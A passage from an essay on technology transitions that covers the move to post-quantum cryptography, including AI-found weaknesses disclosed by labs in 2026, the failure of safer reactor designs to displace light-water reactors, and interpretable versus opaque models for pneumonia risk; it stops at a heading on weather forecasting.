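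However, a reduction doesn't prove that the lattice problems are hard, and they might all be easy. Regev's proof is also too loose to give useful figures for the sizes people use, so designers choose those sizes by estimating how much computation the best known attack would take, as they do for RSA. To keep keys small, ML-KEM uses equations whose coefficients follow a pattern. The corresponding proofs cover only lattices with a similar pattern, on which the problems may be easier than on lattices in general.

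### Broken candidates

In July 2022 NIST picked a scheme called SIKE for a fourth round of study. SIKE relied on maps between elliptic curves and had attractively small keys. Later that month, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru of KU Leuven broke it. Their program recovered a key for the smallest version in about an hour on a single core of an ordinary, non-quantum processor. The attack used a theorem from 1997. Cryptographers had studied the idea behind SIKE for eleven years without noticing that the theorem applied to it. Earlier in 2022, Ward Beullens had broken Rainbow, a signature scheme that had reached the final round, with a weekend of computation on a laptop.

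AI is now also helping to find weaknesses in newer schemes. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a newer signature scheme that no production system uses. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted by Willison (2026), described the transition as a move to algorithms based on "novel problems" and thought it an excellent time for AI to get good at attacking them. He is right that a flaw does much less harm if it is found before adoption. But SIKE was broken after eleven years of public study, which shows how little such study can guarantee.

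In November 2026 Anthropic shared an attack on the patterned lattices themselves. A group of outside cryptographers assessed it in CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). The attack needs a quantum computer, and for problems with a fixed number of components, each of size *n*, its running time grows roughly as

*n*<sup>*O*(log *n*)</sup>,

which is far slower growth than cryptographers had expected. At the sizes in use it is hopeless. Even 2<sup>1000</sup> quantum operations would fall far short of breaking the smallest versions of the standards, and the best earlier attacks are much cheaper, though also out of reach. ML-KEM also gains strength by adding components, not by enlarging them, so the new growth rate doesn't translate directly into weaker keys.

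CIRG still expects improvements to the attack. It advises organisations to continue the transition, because a quantum computer would break RSA and elliptic curves with far less effort. It also advises them to use the highest security level that is practical for them, and wants NIST to standardise schemes with more varied foundations, even if they are somewhat less efficient. NIST (2026) assessed the same results and remains confident in its standards.

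### From the competition to the deadlines

NIST began its selection process in 2016, according to the NCCoE's *Migration to Post-Quantum Cryptography*. By the end of 2017 it had accepted 69 submissions as complete, and anyone could try to break them. It chose four in July 2022 and published standards for three of these on 13 August 2024: ML-KEM for key establishment, and ML-DSA and SLH-DSA for signatures. SLH-DSA relies only on hash functions rather than lattices. Cryptographers have studied hash functions for decades, but SLH-DSA's smallest signatures take up nearly 8,000 bytes. In March 2025 NIST also chose HQC, which is based on error-correcting codes, as a backup for ML-KEM.

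*Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, October 2026) sets out how NIST will retire the old methods. The first step is deprecation, meaning that people may still use a method but must accept the risk. The 2024 draft would have deprecated only the shorter keys after 2030, but the final version covers all approved sizes of RSA and elliptic curves (Ivezic, *NIST IR 8547 Final*, 2026). Cooley's *Quantum Computing EOs Create Immediate Compliance Deadlines, New Federal Partnership Opportunities* (2026) explains the earlier deadlines in the president's June 2026 order, and GSMA's *Post Quantum Government Initiatives by Country and Region* gives Australia's.

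| Where | What must happen | By when |
|---|---|---|
| Most important US federal systems | New key establishment | End of 2030 |
| US federal contractors, under a planned rule | Compliance with the new standards | End of 2030 |
| Most important US federal systems | New signatures | End of 2031 |
| Everything that follows NIST standards | RSA and elliptic curves deprecated | After 2030 |
| Everything that follows NIST standards | RSA and elliptic curves disallowed | After 2035 |
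| Australia | Complete transition | 2030 |

Adoption has been uneven. In October 2025 Cloudflare reported that more than half of the human web traffic reaching its network used post-quantum key establishment. Most of the people using it had done nothing except let their browsers update. Large organisations with old equipment are much further behind. According to EconoTimes, the US Government Accountability Office found in October 2026 that none of 24 major federal agencies had fully carried out three preparatory practices. The agencies lacked expertise, inventories of their systems, ways to fund the change and plans for testing.

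Most of that web traffic is *hybrid*. The browser and the website run both an elliptic-curve exchange and ML-KEM and mix the two resulting secrets into one key, so an attacker has to break both. Google and Cloudflare tested a hybrid of an elliptic curve and SIKE in 2019, and when SIKE failed three years later, the elliptic curve still protected the recorded test traffic. NIST warns that hybrids add complexity, cost and some new security risks. A quantum computer would also break the elliptic-curve half, leaving only the lattice-based ML-KEM to protect the key. CIRG therefore encourages hybrids that combine different mathematical foundations.

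### The announcements of December 2026

On 2 December 2026 the NSA told the owners of the most sensitive US government networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography. Besides the risk from quantum computers, it cited discoveries, privately disclosed by AI companies, that affect some cryptography now in use. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the agency also told operators to find and remove several unapproved methods, some of them common on websites. The White House cyber office (ONCD), NSA, and CISA judged in a joint statement that there was no "immediate and widespread threat". *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that eight technology companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, backed the call the same day. British cybersecurity officials confirmed that the discovery existed and also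 saw no immediate threat, according to a report from The Register quoted in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026).

Three days later Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) gave a fuller account. Researchers at each company had discovered flaws in part of the cryptography that internet security depends on while testing unreleased models. The flaws are in the mathematics, so fixing a program's code would not remove them. They do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards and are unrelated to Anthropic's lattice results. Both companies moved up the migration of their own systems from several years away to the first half of 2027.

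The companies have not named the algorithms or published their methods, and they are keeping the exact dates of discovery secret. There is also no public estimate of how much work an attack would take. Matthew Prince, the head of Cloudflare, who had been briefed, told people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves needs replacing. That is sensible for planning but doesn't identify the weakness. Geller (2026), in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, found experts who saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption but still recommended moving quickly.

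Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, criticizes the secrecy and argues that the government should brief cryptographers and let them speak, because panic is a wasteful way to run a large upgrade. Citing Reuters, he adds that the NSA has already made the labs stop AI research on cryptography, and he thinks such bans are unwise and won't work. Anthropic and OpenAI also defend the research, arguing that early discovery gives defenders time. Withholding the details seems easier to justify here because a replacement exists, and operators can adopt it without knowing them. But without the details, an operator with a small staff can't tell which systems to fix first.

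### Why a theoretical warning was enough

Shor's result was unusually precise. It showed which problems a quantum computer would make easy, and therefore which products would fail. The only open question was when somebody would build one. RSA's users can't find a way around a theorem, as chipmakers could around the heat limit that IBM's engineers had predicted. People gave up RSA because they could predict a specific failure, not because its workings were obscure, and many accepted a less familiar technology in exchange. This limits how far the case can support replacing other technologies.

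Practical conditions also made the replacement easier. NIST ran an open competition whose results companies and many foreign governments were willing to follow, so buyers didn't have to choose among dozens of schemes. A few firms control the main browsers and a large share of web servers, so they could change both ends of a connection. ML-KEM does the same job as the key exchange it replaces and takes about as little computing time. It adds roughly a kilobyte in each direction, which most users never notice.

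Signatures are harder to replace. By Regenscheid's figures, the smallest ML-DSA signature takes 2,420 bytes, against 384 for a comparable RSA signature, and a secure web connection may need several. Many devices also check signatures in hardware that nobody can update.

Even with these advantages, the change has been slow. The NSA announced in 2015, twenty-one years after Shor's result, that it would move to quantum-resistant methods, and NIST opened its competition the following year. By then laboratories had built small quantum computers, and the threat no longer looked purely theoretical. If organisations keep to NIST's timetable, some will still be using RSA in 2035, forty-one years after Shor showed how to break it.

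## Nuclear reactors, where safer designs did not take over

The nuclear industry has had stronger reasons to change its technology than governments had when a theorem led them to begin replacing RSA. Serious accidents happened at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, and tests in 1986 showed that a different kind of reactor can lose its cooling at full power without damage. Yet light-water reactors, the kind that failed at Three Mile Island and Fukushima, still make up about 90% of the world's nuclear capacity. The industry mostly modified and reanalysed its existing reactors, and for decades Western utilities ordered very few new ones.

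### Why a reactor needs cooling after shutdown

In a reactor, uranium atoms split and release heat and neutrons, and the neutrons split more atoms. Most designs need a *moderator*, a material that slows the neutrons so that they split uranium more readily, and a *coolant*, which carries the heat away to make steam for a turbine. A light-water reactor uses ordinary water for both. Its fuel is uranium oxide in thin metal tubes. In the most common type, the pressurised water reactor, pumps drive water past the tubes at about 150 times atmospheric pressure.

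If the water boils away, the chain reaction stops, because nothing is left to slow the neutrons. Operators can also stop it within seconds by inserting control rods, which absorb neutrons. But the fragments of the split atoms are radioactive and keep giving off heat. As a fraction of full power, this *decay heat* is roughly

0.062 × [*t*<sup>−0.2</sup> − (*t* + *T*)<sup>−0.2</sup>],

where *t* is the number of seconds since shutdown and *T* the number of seconds the reactor ran before it. A large reactor that has produced 3,000 megawatts of heat for a year still produces about 180 megawatts one second after shutdown, 30 after an hour and 13 after a day. At that point it can boil away 20 tonnes of water an hour. If nobody replaces the water, the fuel melts, and the hot metal tubes react with steam to make hydrogen, which can explode.

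Most light-water reactors prevent this with pumps, valves and emergency generators. A *passive* safety system works without outside power, for example by letting a tank drain into the reactor by gravity, though a valve may still have to open and the tank eventually runs dry. *Inherent* safety means that a reactor's materials and physics rule out a particular accident. Because a reactor can be inherently safe against one accident and vulnerable to another, the International Atomic Energy Agency advised against calling a whole reactor "inherently safe", according to *The pebble bed reactor at the Shidaowan nuclear power plant*, by the German safety organisation GRS.

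### How water won

In *Nuclear Power Reactors* (1990), the economist Robin Cowan attributed the dominance of light-water reactors to lock-in. He argued that the US Navy had developed light water heavily for submarines and that other technologies never caught up, even though light water was probably not the best choice for power stations.

The Navy had good reasons to choose water reactors. Touran (2020), in *Nuclear Reactor Development History*, explains that neutrons travel only a fifth as far in water as in graphite, the main alternative moderator, so a water reactor can be small enough for a submarine. Sailors also knew how to handle water. The Navy tried liquid sodium in a second submarine, the *Seawolf*, but its steam equipment leaked, and the Navy later replaced the sodium reactor with a water reactor. A small core was less of an advantage on land, and it concentrates the decay heat.

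The government then paid to adapt the design for power plants on land. Officials turned a cancelled aircraft carrier project into the first American commercial nuclear plant, at Shippingport in Pennsylvania, which opened in 1957 and cost about ten times as much to build as a fossil-fuel plant of the same output. Later demonstration plants received free research and fuel. In 1963 General Electric offered a plant at Oyster Creek in New Jersey for a fixed price that could compete with coal. General Electric and Westinghouse sold a dozen reactors on such terms over about three years and struggled to make money on them. The offer still had the effect that Arthur's model predicts for early sales. Within four years utilities had ordered 75 light-water reactors, according to Vine's *Abridged History of Reactor and Fuel Cycle Technologies Development* (2011).

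Critics of this account argue that light water won because it worked. The US government paid for a wide range of alternatives, and Touran describes how several failed. At Hallam in Nebraska, the metal cladding around the graphite in a sodium-cooled reactor ruptured. At Piqua in Ohio, an oil-like coolant left hard carbon deposits on the fuel. Reactors that reheated their steam in the core corroded. Breakthrough Journal argues that utilities could buy proven light-water plants at competitive prices in the 1960s and 1970s, so they had little reason to finance anything else.

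Britain provides a rough test because in the 1960s it chose its own advanced gas-cooled reactor over American light-water designs. Richard Jones notes in *Revisiting the UK's nuclear AGR programme* that critics have called this one of the worst decisions a British government ever made. But Britain built too few of these reactors to benefit from long production runs.

The two explanations are compatible. Light water was cheaper and better tested by the mid-1960s, partly because the Navy had paid for the testing. There is much less evidence for the claim in *Technology lock-in accidents* (2018) that light water blocked designs that were both safer and more economical. Nobody spent enough on those designs to find out what they would have cost. According to Physics Today, Milton Shaw, who ran the US government's reactor research, also narrowed the field by concentrating that research on a single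 alternative, the sodium-cooled breeder, which makes more fuel than it uses.

### The EBR-II tests

The Experimental Breeder Reactor II (EBR-II), a sodium-cooled reactor in Idaho, provided the most striking safety demonstration. It generated 62.5 megawatts of heat and about 20 megawatts of electricity. Its core and pumps sat in a large tank of liquid sodium, which conducts heat very well and doesn't need high pressure to stay liquid. The reactor had no moderator and used a metal alloy fuel instead of the usual oxide.

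On 3 April 1986, engineers running the EBR-II reactor at full power disabled the automatic shutdown for loss of coolant flow and cut power to the pumps. As the flow slowed, the sodium in the core grew hotter and the core expanded. More neutrons escaped, and the chain reaction died away without any action by the operators. In a second test that day, the engineers blocked the route by which heat leaves the sodium tank, and the reactor again shut itself down. *Results and Implications of the EBR-II Inherent Safety Demonstration Tests* (Planchon, Golden and colleagues, 1987) reports no damage in either test.

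A short calculation predicts the result of the second test. Physicists describe the tendency of a chain reaction to grow or shrink as its *reactivity*, which is zero at steady power, and measure it in units called dollars. When EBR-II's fuel cooled from full power to zero, the reactor gained 0.30 dollars. Each degree Celsius of warming in the sodium entering the core took away about 0.0072. The chain reaction should therefore stop once that sodium has warmed by

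0.30/0.0072 ≈ 42°C,

which is close to what happened. Metal fuel made this possible. It conducts heat well, so it runs only a little hotter than the sodium, and the reactor gains little reactivity when it cools. Oxide fuel runs much hotter. If the gain were five times as large, the sodium would have to warm by about 210°C.

Engineers could analyze EBR-II unusually well. They ran 19 loss-of-flow tests, starting at 17 per cent of full power, and compared each result with their predictions before going further. But their precautions show the limits of the reactor's inherent safety. They altered the pump drives so that the pumps took about 95 seconds to stop, since a sudden stop at high power could have overheated the fuel. Even so, their pessimistic estimate for the harshest test put the fuel cladding at 802°C, above the usual limit of 715°C. To show that a higher limit was safe, they had to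 heat fuel samples until the samples failed. They also kept a backup shutdown system ready and disconnected the motors that could withdraw the control rods, because a withdrawal during the test could have overpowered the natural feedback.

Sodium burns in air and reacts violently with water, and if it boils in a large core, it can speed up the chain reaction. The US government ended the programme in 1994, largely because of its cost and the fear that breeder technology would help spread nuclear weapons.

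### Coated fuel and the HTR-PM

Gas-cooled reactors with coated fuel instead use fuel that can withstand the heat. Each particle is about a millimetre across and has a uranium core surrounded by porous carbon, dense carbon, silicon carbide and a second layer of dense carbon. These layers hold in radioactive material at temperatures up to about 1,600°C. In a *pebble-bed* reactor, manufacturers press 10,000 to 20,000 particles into a graphite ball the size of a billiard ball. Helium flows between the balls, and the graphite slows the neutrons.

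The core must also lose decay heat through its walls fast enough to stay below that temperature. This requires a small core and a low power density, about 3 megawatts per cubic metre compared with about 100 in a pressurised water reactor. Doubling every dimension of the core produces eight times as much heat but only four times as much surface for it to escape through. Each of the two reactors at China's HTR-PM plant in Shandong produces 250 megawatts of heat, so it would take twelve of them to match one large light-water reactor. Keeping the reactors small for safety therefore gives up the savings that come from building large ones.

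The HTR-PM began commercial operation in December 2023. Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2024) describe tests in which engineers cut all power to the cooling equipment of each reactor in turn, while it ran at 200 megawatts. Temperatures stabilised in about 35 hours and the fuel did not deteriorate, according to New Atlas. GRS points out that the control rods went in as usual, so the tests showed that the reactor could remove its decay heat, but not that it could stop the chain reaction without rods. Removing decay heat is still the more important result, because the reactors at Fukushima stopped their chain reactions correctly and then melted from decay heat.

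GRS also lists accidents the tests did not cover. Air or water entering the core can corrode the graphite, and water can speed up the chain reaction. The HTR-PM has no pressure-tight containment building and relies on its fuel particles to hold in the radioactivity. Englert, Frieß and Ramana (2017), in *Accident Scenarios Involving Pebble Bed High Temperature Reactors*, argue that some particles fail even in normal operation, letting radioactive material build up that an accident could release. In *Report Finds That ‘Advanced’ Nuclear Reactor Designs Are No Better* (2021), the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group often critical of the industry, judged sodium-cooled, gas-cooled and molten-salt designs no better than light-water reactors and in some respects significantly worse.

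Pebble-bed reactors have a poor commercial record. Germany's large plant closed in 1989 after running for the equivalent of 423 days at full power. South Africa abandoned another after its estimated cost rose eightfold, to at least $1.8 billion, according to WISE International's *High-temperature, gas-cooled zombie SMRs*.

### Weinberg's case for starting again

Alvin Weinberg, who had led the laboratory team that proposed pressurised water for submarines, argued in the 1980s that nuclear power needed a second era based on inherently safe reactors. He based part of his case on a 1975 study for American regulators, which put the chance of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. At that rate, 100 reactors would have one core melt every 200 years on average, while 5,000, roughly the number a world running mainly on nuclear power might need, would have one every four years.

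He also thought the public would not trust such estimates, because they depend on experts anticipating every way a plant could fail. A reactor whose safety followed from a few physical facts would be easier for sceptics to check. One of his candidates was a Swedish design called PIUS, which surrounded the core with a pool of water containing boron, a strong absorber of neutrons. Pressure from the running pumps kept this water out. If the pumps stopped, it would flow in, end the chain reaction and cool the fuel.

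Experience since then supports his distrust of the numbers. By the mid-2020s the world's power reactors had run for about 20,000 reactor-years. The 1975 estimate implies one core melt in that time, but Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima had five in total. The comparison is rough because the estimate covered only American light-water reactors and a single tsunami caused three of the five melts.

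Utilities accepted only part of his argument. Vine describes a survey in the early 1980s in which American utility executives asked for simpler and safer reactors but rejected every radical departure from light-water designs. Nobody built PIUS, and reactor makers instead offered light-water reactors with passive cooling. Westinghouse's AP1000, for instance, has a water tank on its roof that can cool the plant for three days without power or operators. Even this cautious approach was expensive. The only two AP1000s in the United States, which opened in 2023 and 2024, together cost more than $30 billion.

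### What the accidents changed

At Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979, a valve stuck open and cooling water escaped. Misleading instruments led the operators to reduce the emergency water supply, and about half the core melted. The containment building held in nearly all the radioactivity. Afterward, the industry set up an institute to inspect plants and spread good practice, and regulators demanded better training, instruments and equipment.

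They also made more use of *probabilistic risk assessment*, in which analysts trace chains of failures and multiply their probabilities. Suppose a plant loses outside power once in 20 years, each of its two emergency generators fails to start one time in 50, and engineers fail to restore power in time in one case out of 10. The yearly chance of a melt by this route is

1/20 × 1/50 × 1/50 × 1/10 = 1/500,000.

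This helps engineers find the weakest part of an existing plant. But it assumes that the generators fail independently, much as the designers of N-version programming assumed that errors in separate programs were independent. If a flood disables the outside power and both generators once in 1,000 years, the chance rises to 1 in 10,000. In March 2011 a tsunami flooded the generators at Fukushima, and three reactor cores melted. Regulators in many countries then required portable pumps and generators, better flood protection and, in some places, filtered vents.

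Retrofits like these were much cheaper than replacing a plant that its owner had already paid for. Each accident could also be explained without faulting all light-water reactors. Engineers could blame a valve and poor training at Three Mile Island, a peculiarly Soviet design at Chernobyl, and a low sea wall at Fukushima. Regulators could approve, reject or close a reactor, but they could not make a utility buy a different kind.

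A new design also needs customers, and the accidents helped to drive them away. About 120 American reactor orders were cancelled after the events of the 1970s. Vine lists the Three Mile Island accident as one cause among several, including the oil crisis, which helped to cut growth in American energy use from 7 per cent a year to 1 or 2 per cent. Germany responded to Fukushima by abandoning nuclear power and closed its last reactors in 2023. Many of the people most worried about nuclear safety wanted no reactors at all, so they did not campaign for safer ones.

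### The RBMK and Ignalina

The Soviet RBMK, the reactor type that exploded at Chernobyl, used graphite to slow the neutrons and water only to cool the fuel. Because water also absorbs some neutrons, the chain reaction could speed up when the water boiled, producing more heat and more boiling.

| Reactor | Moderator | Coolant | What happens if cooling fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light water | Water | Water | Chain reaction stops, but decay heat can melt the fuel |
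| RBMK | Graphite | Water | Chain reaction may speed up |
| HTR-PM | Graphite | Helium | Chain reaction fades and heat escapes through the walls |
| EBR-II | None | Sodium | Expansion stops the chain reaction and the sodium absorbs the heat |

The control rods made this worse, because their graphite tips could briefly increase the reaction as they entered the core. Soviet engineers had noticed this effect in 1983 while starting up a reactor at Ignalina in Lithuania, but nobody corrected it before the explosion of 26 April 1986.

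After the accident, engineers gave the remaining RBMKs richer fuel, extra neutron absorbers and faster control rods, which cut the effect of boiling to about a sixth of what it had been. The three surviving reactors at Chernobyl returned to service, and the last ran until December 2000. Seven RBMKs were still running in Russia in early 2025. However, the Soviet Union stopped starting new ones, and Russia has been replacing the oldest with pressurised water reactors, so the accident did help a safer light-water design displace the RBMK there.

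Ignalina's two reactors closed much sooner. The European Union considered the RBMK too expensive to bring up to Western standards and made closure a condition of Lithuania's membership. Lithuania agreed because it valued membership much more than the reactors. It shut one at the end of 2004 and the other at the end of 2009, although they had been producing most of its electricity and Western governments had helped pay for safety improvements. The EU paid much of the cost of dismantling them but did not supply a better reactor. Lithuania planned a new nuclear plant, never built it, and came to rely mainly on imported electricity.

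### Advanced reactors in late 2026

American regulators are now approving alternatives to light-water reactors. On 9 November 2026 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) permitted X-energy and the chemical maker Dow to build four Xe-100 pebble-bed reactors at a chemical plant in Seadrift, Texas. According to the NRC (2026), it was the first American construction permit for a high-temperature gas-cooled reactor in nearly 60 years, and the third for an advanced reactor in 2026. The review took less than 18 months, so licensing may no longer be the main obstacle. But the project still needs an operating licence, and Dow is not expected to decide whether to go ahead before 2028 (Martucci, 2026, *Another novel nuclear project gets green light to start construction*).

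TerraPower, a company founded by Bill Gates, has begun work in Wyoming on Natrium, a sodium-cooled reactor with metal fuel like EBR-II's. Its lead contractor, Bechtel, left the project in September 2026. TerraPower is looking for a replacement and still plans to start the plant in 2031 (Bleizeffer, 2026, *Lead contractor pulls out of Gates’ Natrium nuclear power plant project*).

The buyers mainly want heat and electricity with low carbon emissions. Dow needs high-temperature steam and has ageing equipment to replace (Joule Post, *NRC Grants Xe-100 Construction Permit for 320 MW Dow Plant*, 2026). Zhang and colleagues, quoted by IFLScience, say the plants following the HTR-PM will supply China's petrochemical industry with steam at up to 500°C, as well as electricity. TerraPower is building beside a coal plant and plans to store heat in molten salt so it can sell more electricity when demand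 is high.

Safety matters to these projects partly because it has more commercial value than it did when utilities were building large plants far from cities. A factory can't pipe steam over long distances, so the reactor has to stand close to it, and regulators and neighbours are more likely to accept that if the reactor can survive without power. Even so, many developers of small reactors have chosen light water again, including those behind America's NuScale and a project in Ontario. According to NEI Magazine, the developers of France's Nuward decided after discussions with utilities to redesign their light-water reactor around proven components. American executives had asked for something similar in the 1980s.

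## Learned models against understood ones in pneumonia care and weather forecasting

Researchers in medicine and weather forecasting can compare models that learn from past cases with models whose workings people understand, using the same patients or the same days. Utilities could rarely compare two kinds of reactor on the same job. In the 1990s an American pneumonia project set its neural networks aside because nobody could tell what they had learned. Weather centres have used neural networks daily since 2025, although nobody can tell what those have learned either. Forecasters can check a forecast against the weather within days, whereas the pneumonia researchers could not have found a dangerous mistake by testing against their data. Neural networks also offered a much bigger improvement in forecasting than in pneumonia care.

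### The pneumonia study

Hospital care for pneumonia cost about 20 times as much as care at home, so Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues in Pittsburgh looked for a way to identify patients who could safely be treated at home. Their 1997 paper, *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality*, used the records of 14,199 adults admitted to 78 hospitals, about 11 per cent of whom had died. The researchers trained eight kinds of model on 9,847 of these patients, using up to 46 facts about each, such as age, breathing rate and blood tests, and tested the models on the other 4,352.

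One method was *logistic regression*, a standard statistical formula that gives each fact a weight and adds up the results. A rule learner produced statements such as "if systolic blood pressure is below 60, predict high risk". The neural network had only about 600 weights, which is tiny by today's standards, but the researchers still described it as a black box.

They then asked what would happen if doctors trusted each model's safest predictions. For every model, fewer than 1.5 per cent had died among the 30 per cent of patients it rated most likely to survive. The eight error rates were within one percentage point of each other, and none differed significantly from that of logistic regression. The researchers estimated that proving a difference would have taken at least 27,000 patients, and more than two million for some pairs of models.

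The neural networks did better on a smaller set of 2,287 patients, some of whom doctors had treated at home. *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia* (Cooper, Abraham and colleagues, 2005) compared models by *AUC*, the chance that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who did badly than to one who did not. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. The best network scored 0.863, the rule learner 0.851 and logistic regression 0.774. The rule learner was not significantly worse than the network. Logistic regression had scored 0.829 with half as much training data, so its poor final result may reflect how the researchers chose its variables.

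### The asthma rule

The project nevertheless decided against using neural networks on patients. Two decades later, *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) explained why. The rule learner had found that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die than other patients. Doctors knew that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, but the rule was true of the records because hospitals usually sent asthma patients straight to intensive care, which worked so well that their death rate fell below the average.

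Suppose that 90 of every 100 asthma patients go to intensive care, where 5 per cent die, and the other 10 get ordinary care, where 20 per cent die. The records then show a death rate of

0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 20% = 6.5%.

A model that learns this figure has made no statistical error, but a doctor deciding whether to send an asthma patient home needs to know the death rate without intensive care, which is 20 per cent or more. Testing the model on other patients from the same hospitals wouldn't reveal the problem, because those patients were treated in the same way. A model that predicted 20 per cent for asthma patients would score worse than one that predicted 6.5. Adding more records of the same kind wouldn't help either, because they would only give a more precise estimate of the death rate with intensive care.

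The researchers knew about the general problem. *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues, 1995) warned that a model trained only on hospital patients assumes that low-risk patients would do as well at home. In 1997 Cooper and colleagues added that the ideal study, sending patients home or to hospital at random, would be unethical. Using the smaller set of patients reduced the problem but did not remove it. The best network would have sent home 394 of the 686 test patients, five of whom had a serious outcome. The doctors sent home 280, of whom five also had a serious outcome. The network's rate was lower, but at least 114 of its 394 patients had been in hospital and may have done well because of it.

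According to Caruana and colleagues, the researchers were sure the networks had also learned the asthma pattern, and they had several ways to remove it. They set the networks aside because they could not tell what else might be wrong. For example, if doctors also treated pregnant women unusually aggressively, a network might predict a lower risk for pregnant patients. Logistic regression had made the same mistake about asthma, but anyone could see and change the weight it gave to asthma.

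Doctors later adopted a readable score instead. *A Prediction Rule to Identify Low-Risk Patients with Community-Acquired Pneumonia* (Fine, Auble and colleagues, 1997) derived it from data on 14,199 inpatients. The score adds up points for age, other illnesses and test results, and sorts patients into five classes. Asthma does not change the score. Doctors had mostly relied on their own judgement before, so the score did not replace a dominant technology.

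### Additive models

By 2015 Caruana and colleagues could offer nearly the accuracy of a neural network in a form that doctors could read. Their model calculates the risk of death *p* from

log(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = *β*<sub>0</sub> + Σ *f*<sub>i</sub>(*x*<sub>i</sub>) + Σ *f*<sub>ij</sub>(*x*<sub>i</sub>, *x*<sub>j</sub>).

Each *f*<sub>i</sub> is a curve, learned from the data, that shows how one fact about the patient raises or lowers the risk. Each *f*<sub>ij</sub> does the same for a pair of facts, such as age and cancer. The starting value *β*<sub>0</sub> is about −2.2, which corresponds to a 10 per cent risk. A fever above 41.5°C adds about 1, which raises the risk to 23 per cent.

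The pneumonia model had 46 single-variable terms and ten pairwise terms. Like the earlier models, it learned to predict lower risk for patients with asthma, but a doctor can see this on a graph and correct it by redrawing the graph. The graphs also showed lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, which the original project had missed. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients also got earlier or more intensive treatment.

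| Method | AUC for deaths among 14,199 inpatients | AUC for serious outcomes among 2,287 patients |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network | About 0.86 | 0.863 |
| Additive model with pairs | 0.858 | Not tested |
| Rule learner | Not reported | 0.851 |
| Logistic regression | 0.843 | 0.774 |

The network's figure for the inpatients is approximate, because Caruana and colleagues say only that it beat logistic regression by about 0.02.

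Readable models have limits too. The curve for age jumps at 67 and again at 86, and Caruana and colleagues can't tell whether this reflects retirement, a change in how doctors treat the very old, or chance. They also built a model of hospital readmissions with more than 4,000 terms. It was as accurate as the best opaque model they tried, but 4,000 graphs are too many to study, so they displayed the six that mattered most for a given patient. The asthma error was easy to spot because it contradicted what every doctor knew, but a false pattern that looked plausible would probably have gone unnoticed.

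### Rudin's argument and its critics

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, generalized from this kind of experience in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018; journal version 2019). She argues that developers should build readable models for decisions in areas such as health care and criminal justice. She objects to the common alternative of building an opaque model and then a simpler one to explain it. If the simple model always agreed with the opaque one, nobody would need the opaque one, but if it disagrees in one case in ten, users can't fully trust either.

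She also denies that readable models are usually less accurate, at least when the data consist of meaningful facts such as a person's age or number of arrests. Many models tend to fit such data about equally well, and some of them are likely to be simple. In one of her examples, three short rules based on age, sex and past offences predicted rearrest about as well as COMPAS, a proprietary score used in American courts. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019), which she co-wrote, adds that most people who use machine learning never try to build a readable model, so they can't know how much accuracy, if any, they would lose by using one.

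The pneumonia results support her view for data of this kind. Images are harder because a single pixel means nothing, and neural networks read X-rays much better than any list of rules. Researchers have built networks that justify a diagnosis by comparing parts of an image with typical examples, but a doctor still has to trust the network's measure of similarity.

The philosopher Alex John London made a broader objection in 2019. Doctors prescribe some drugs without knowing how they work, because trials have shown that they work, and he thinks medicine should judge opaque models in the same way. The pneumonia project could have run a trial of this kind. In 1997 Cooper and colleagues proposed giving a prediction tool to randomly chosen doctors and comparing their patients' outcomes with those of other doctors' patients. This could have exposed the asthma error even in a neural network, but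 possibly only after some asthma patients had been sent home and died.

There is also evidence that readable models help their users less than one would expect. In experiments led by Microsoft researchers, people estimated apartment prices with the help of a simple model. Those who could see how it worked were no better at judging when to follow it than those who couldn't, and they were worse at noticing its large mistakes, perhaps because of the extra detail. In the pneumonia case, by contrast, experts studied the rules at leisure before anyone used them. This difference suggests that readability is more useful for inspecting a model in advance than for checking each prediction in a busy hospital.

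### Opaque models in medical regulation

Regulators have not adopted Rudin's position. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) judges medical software mainly by its performance and does not require models to be interpretable. In 2018 it authorised IDx-DR, which checks photographs of the retina for damage from diabetes and reports a result without a specialist's interpretation. In a trial of 900 patients, it detected about 87 per cent of significant cases and correctly cleared about 90 per cent of the other patients. By mid-2025 the FDA's list of AI devices had more than 1,200 entries, about three quarters of them in radiology. Most makers only had to show that their device was substantially equivalent to an earlier one, which often requires no new clinical trial. Nearly all the models stop learning before they go on sale, as do those covered by engineers' draft standard for neural networks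 in aircraft.

Readability brings one legal advantage. Under a 2016 law, some software that advises doctors is exempt from FDA regulation if the doctors can independently review the basis for its recommendations. The FDA revised its guidance on this exemption in January 2026 but kept that condition. Software that analyses medical images does not qualify.

Opaque models have done best where somebody can check the answer. Specialists can examine the same retinal photograph as the model and decide whether the damage is there, and the treatment a patient later receives does not alter the photograph. Predictions about a patient's future have a worse record. Hundreds of American hospitals predicted sepsis with a proprietary formula from Epic, a medical records company, that the FDA had not reviewed. When researchers at the University of Michigan tested it on their own patients in 2021, it missed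 two thirds of the sepsis cases.

### Physics-based and learned forecasts

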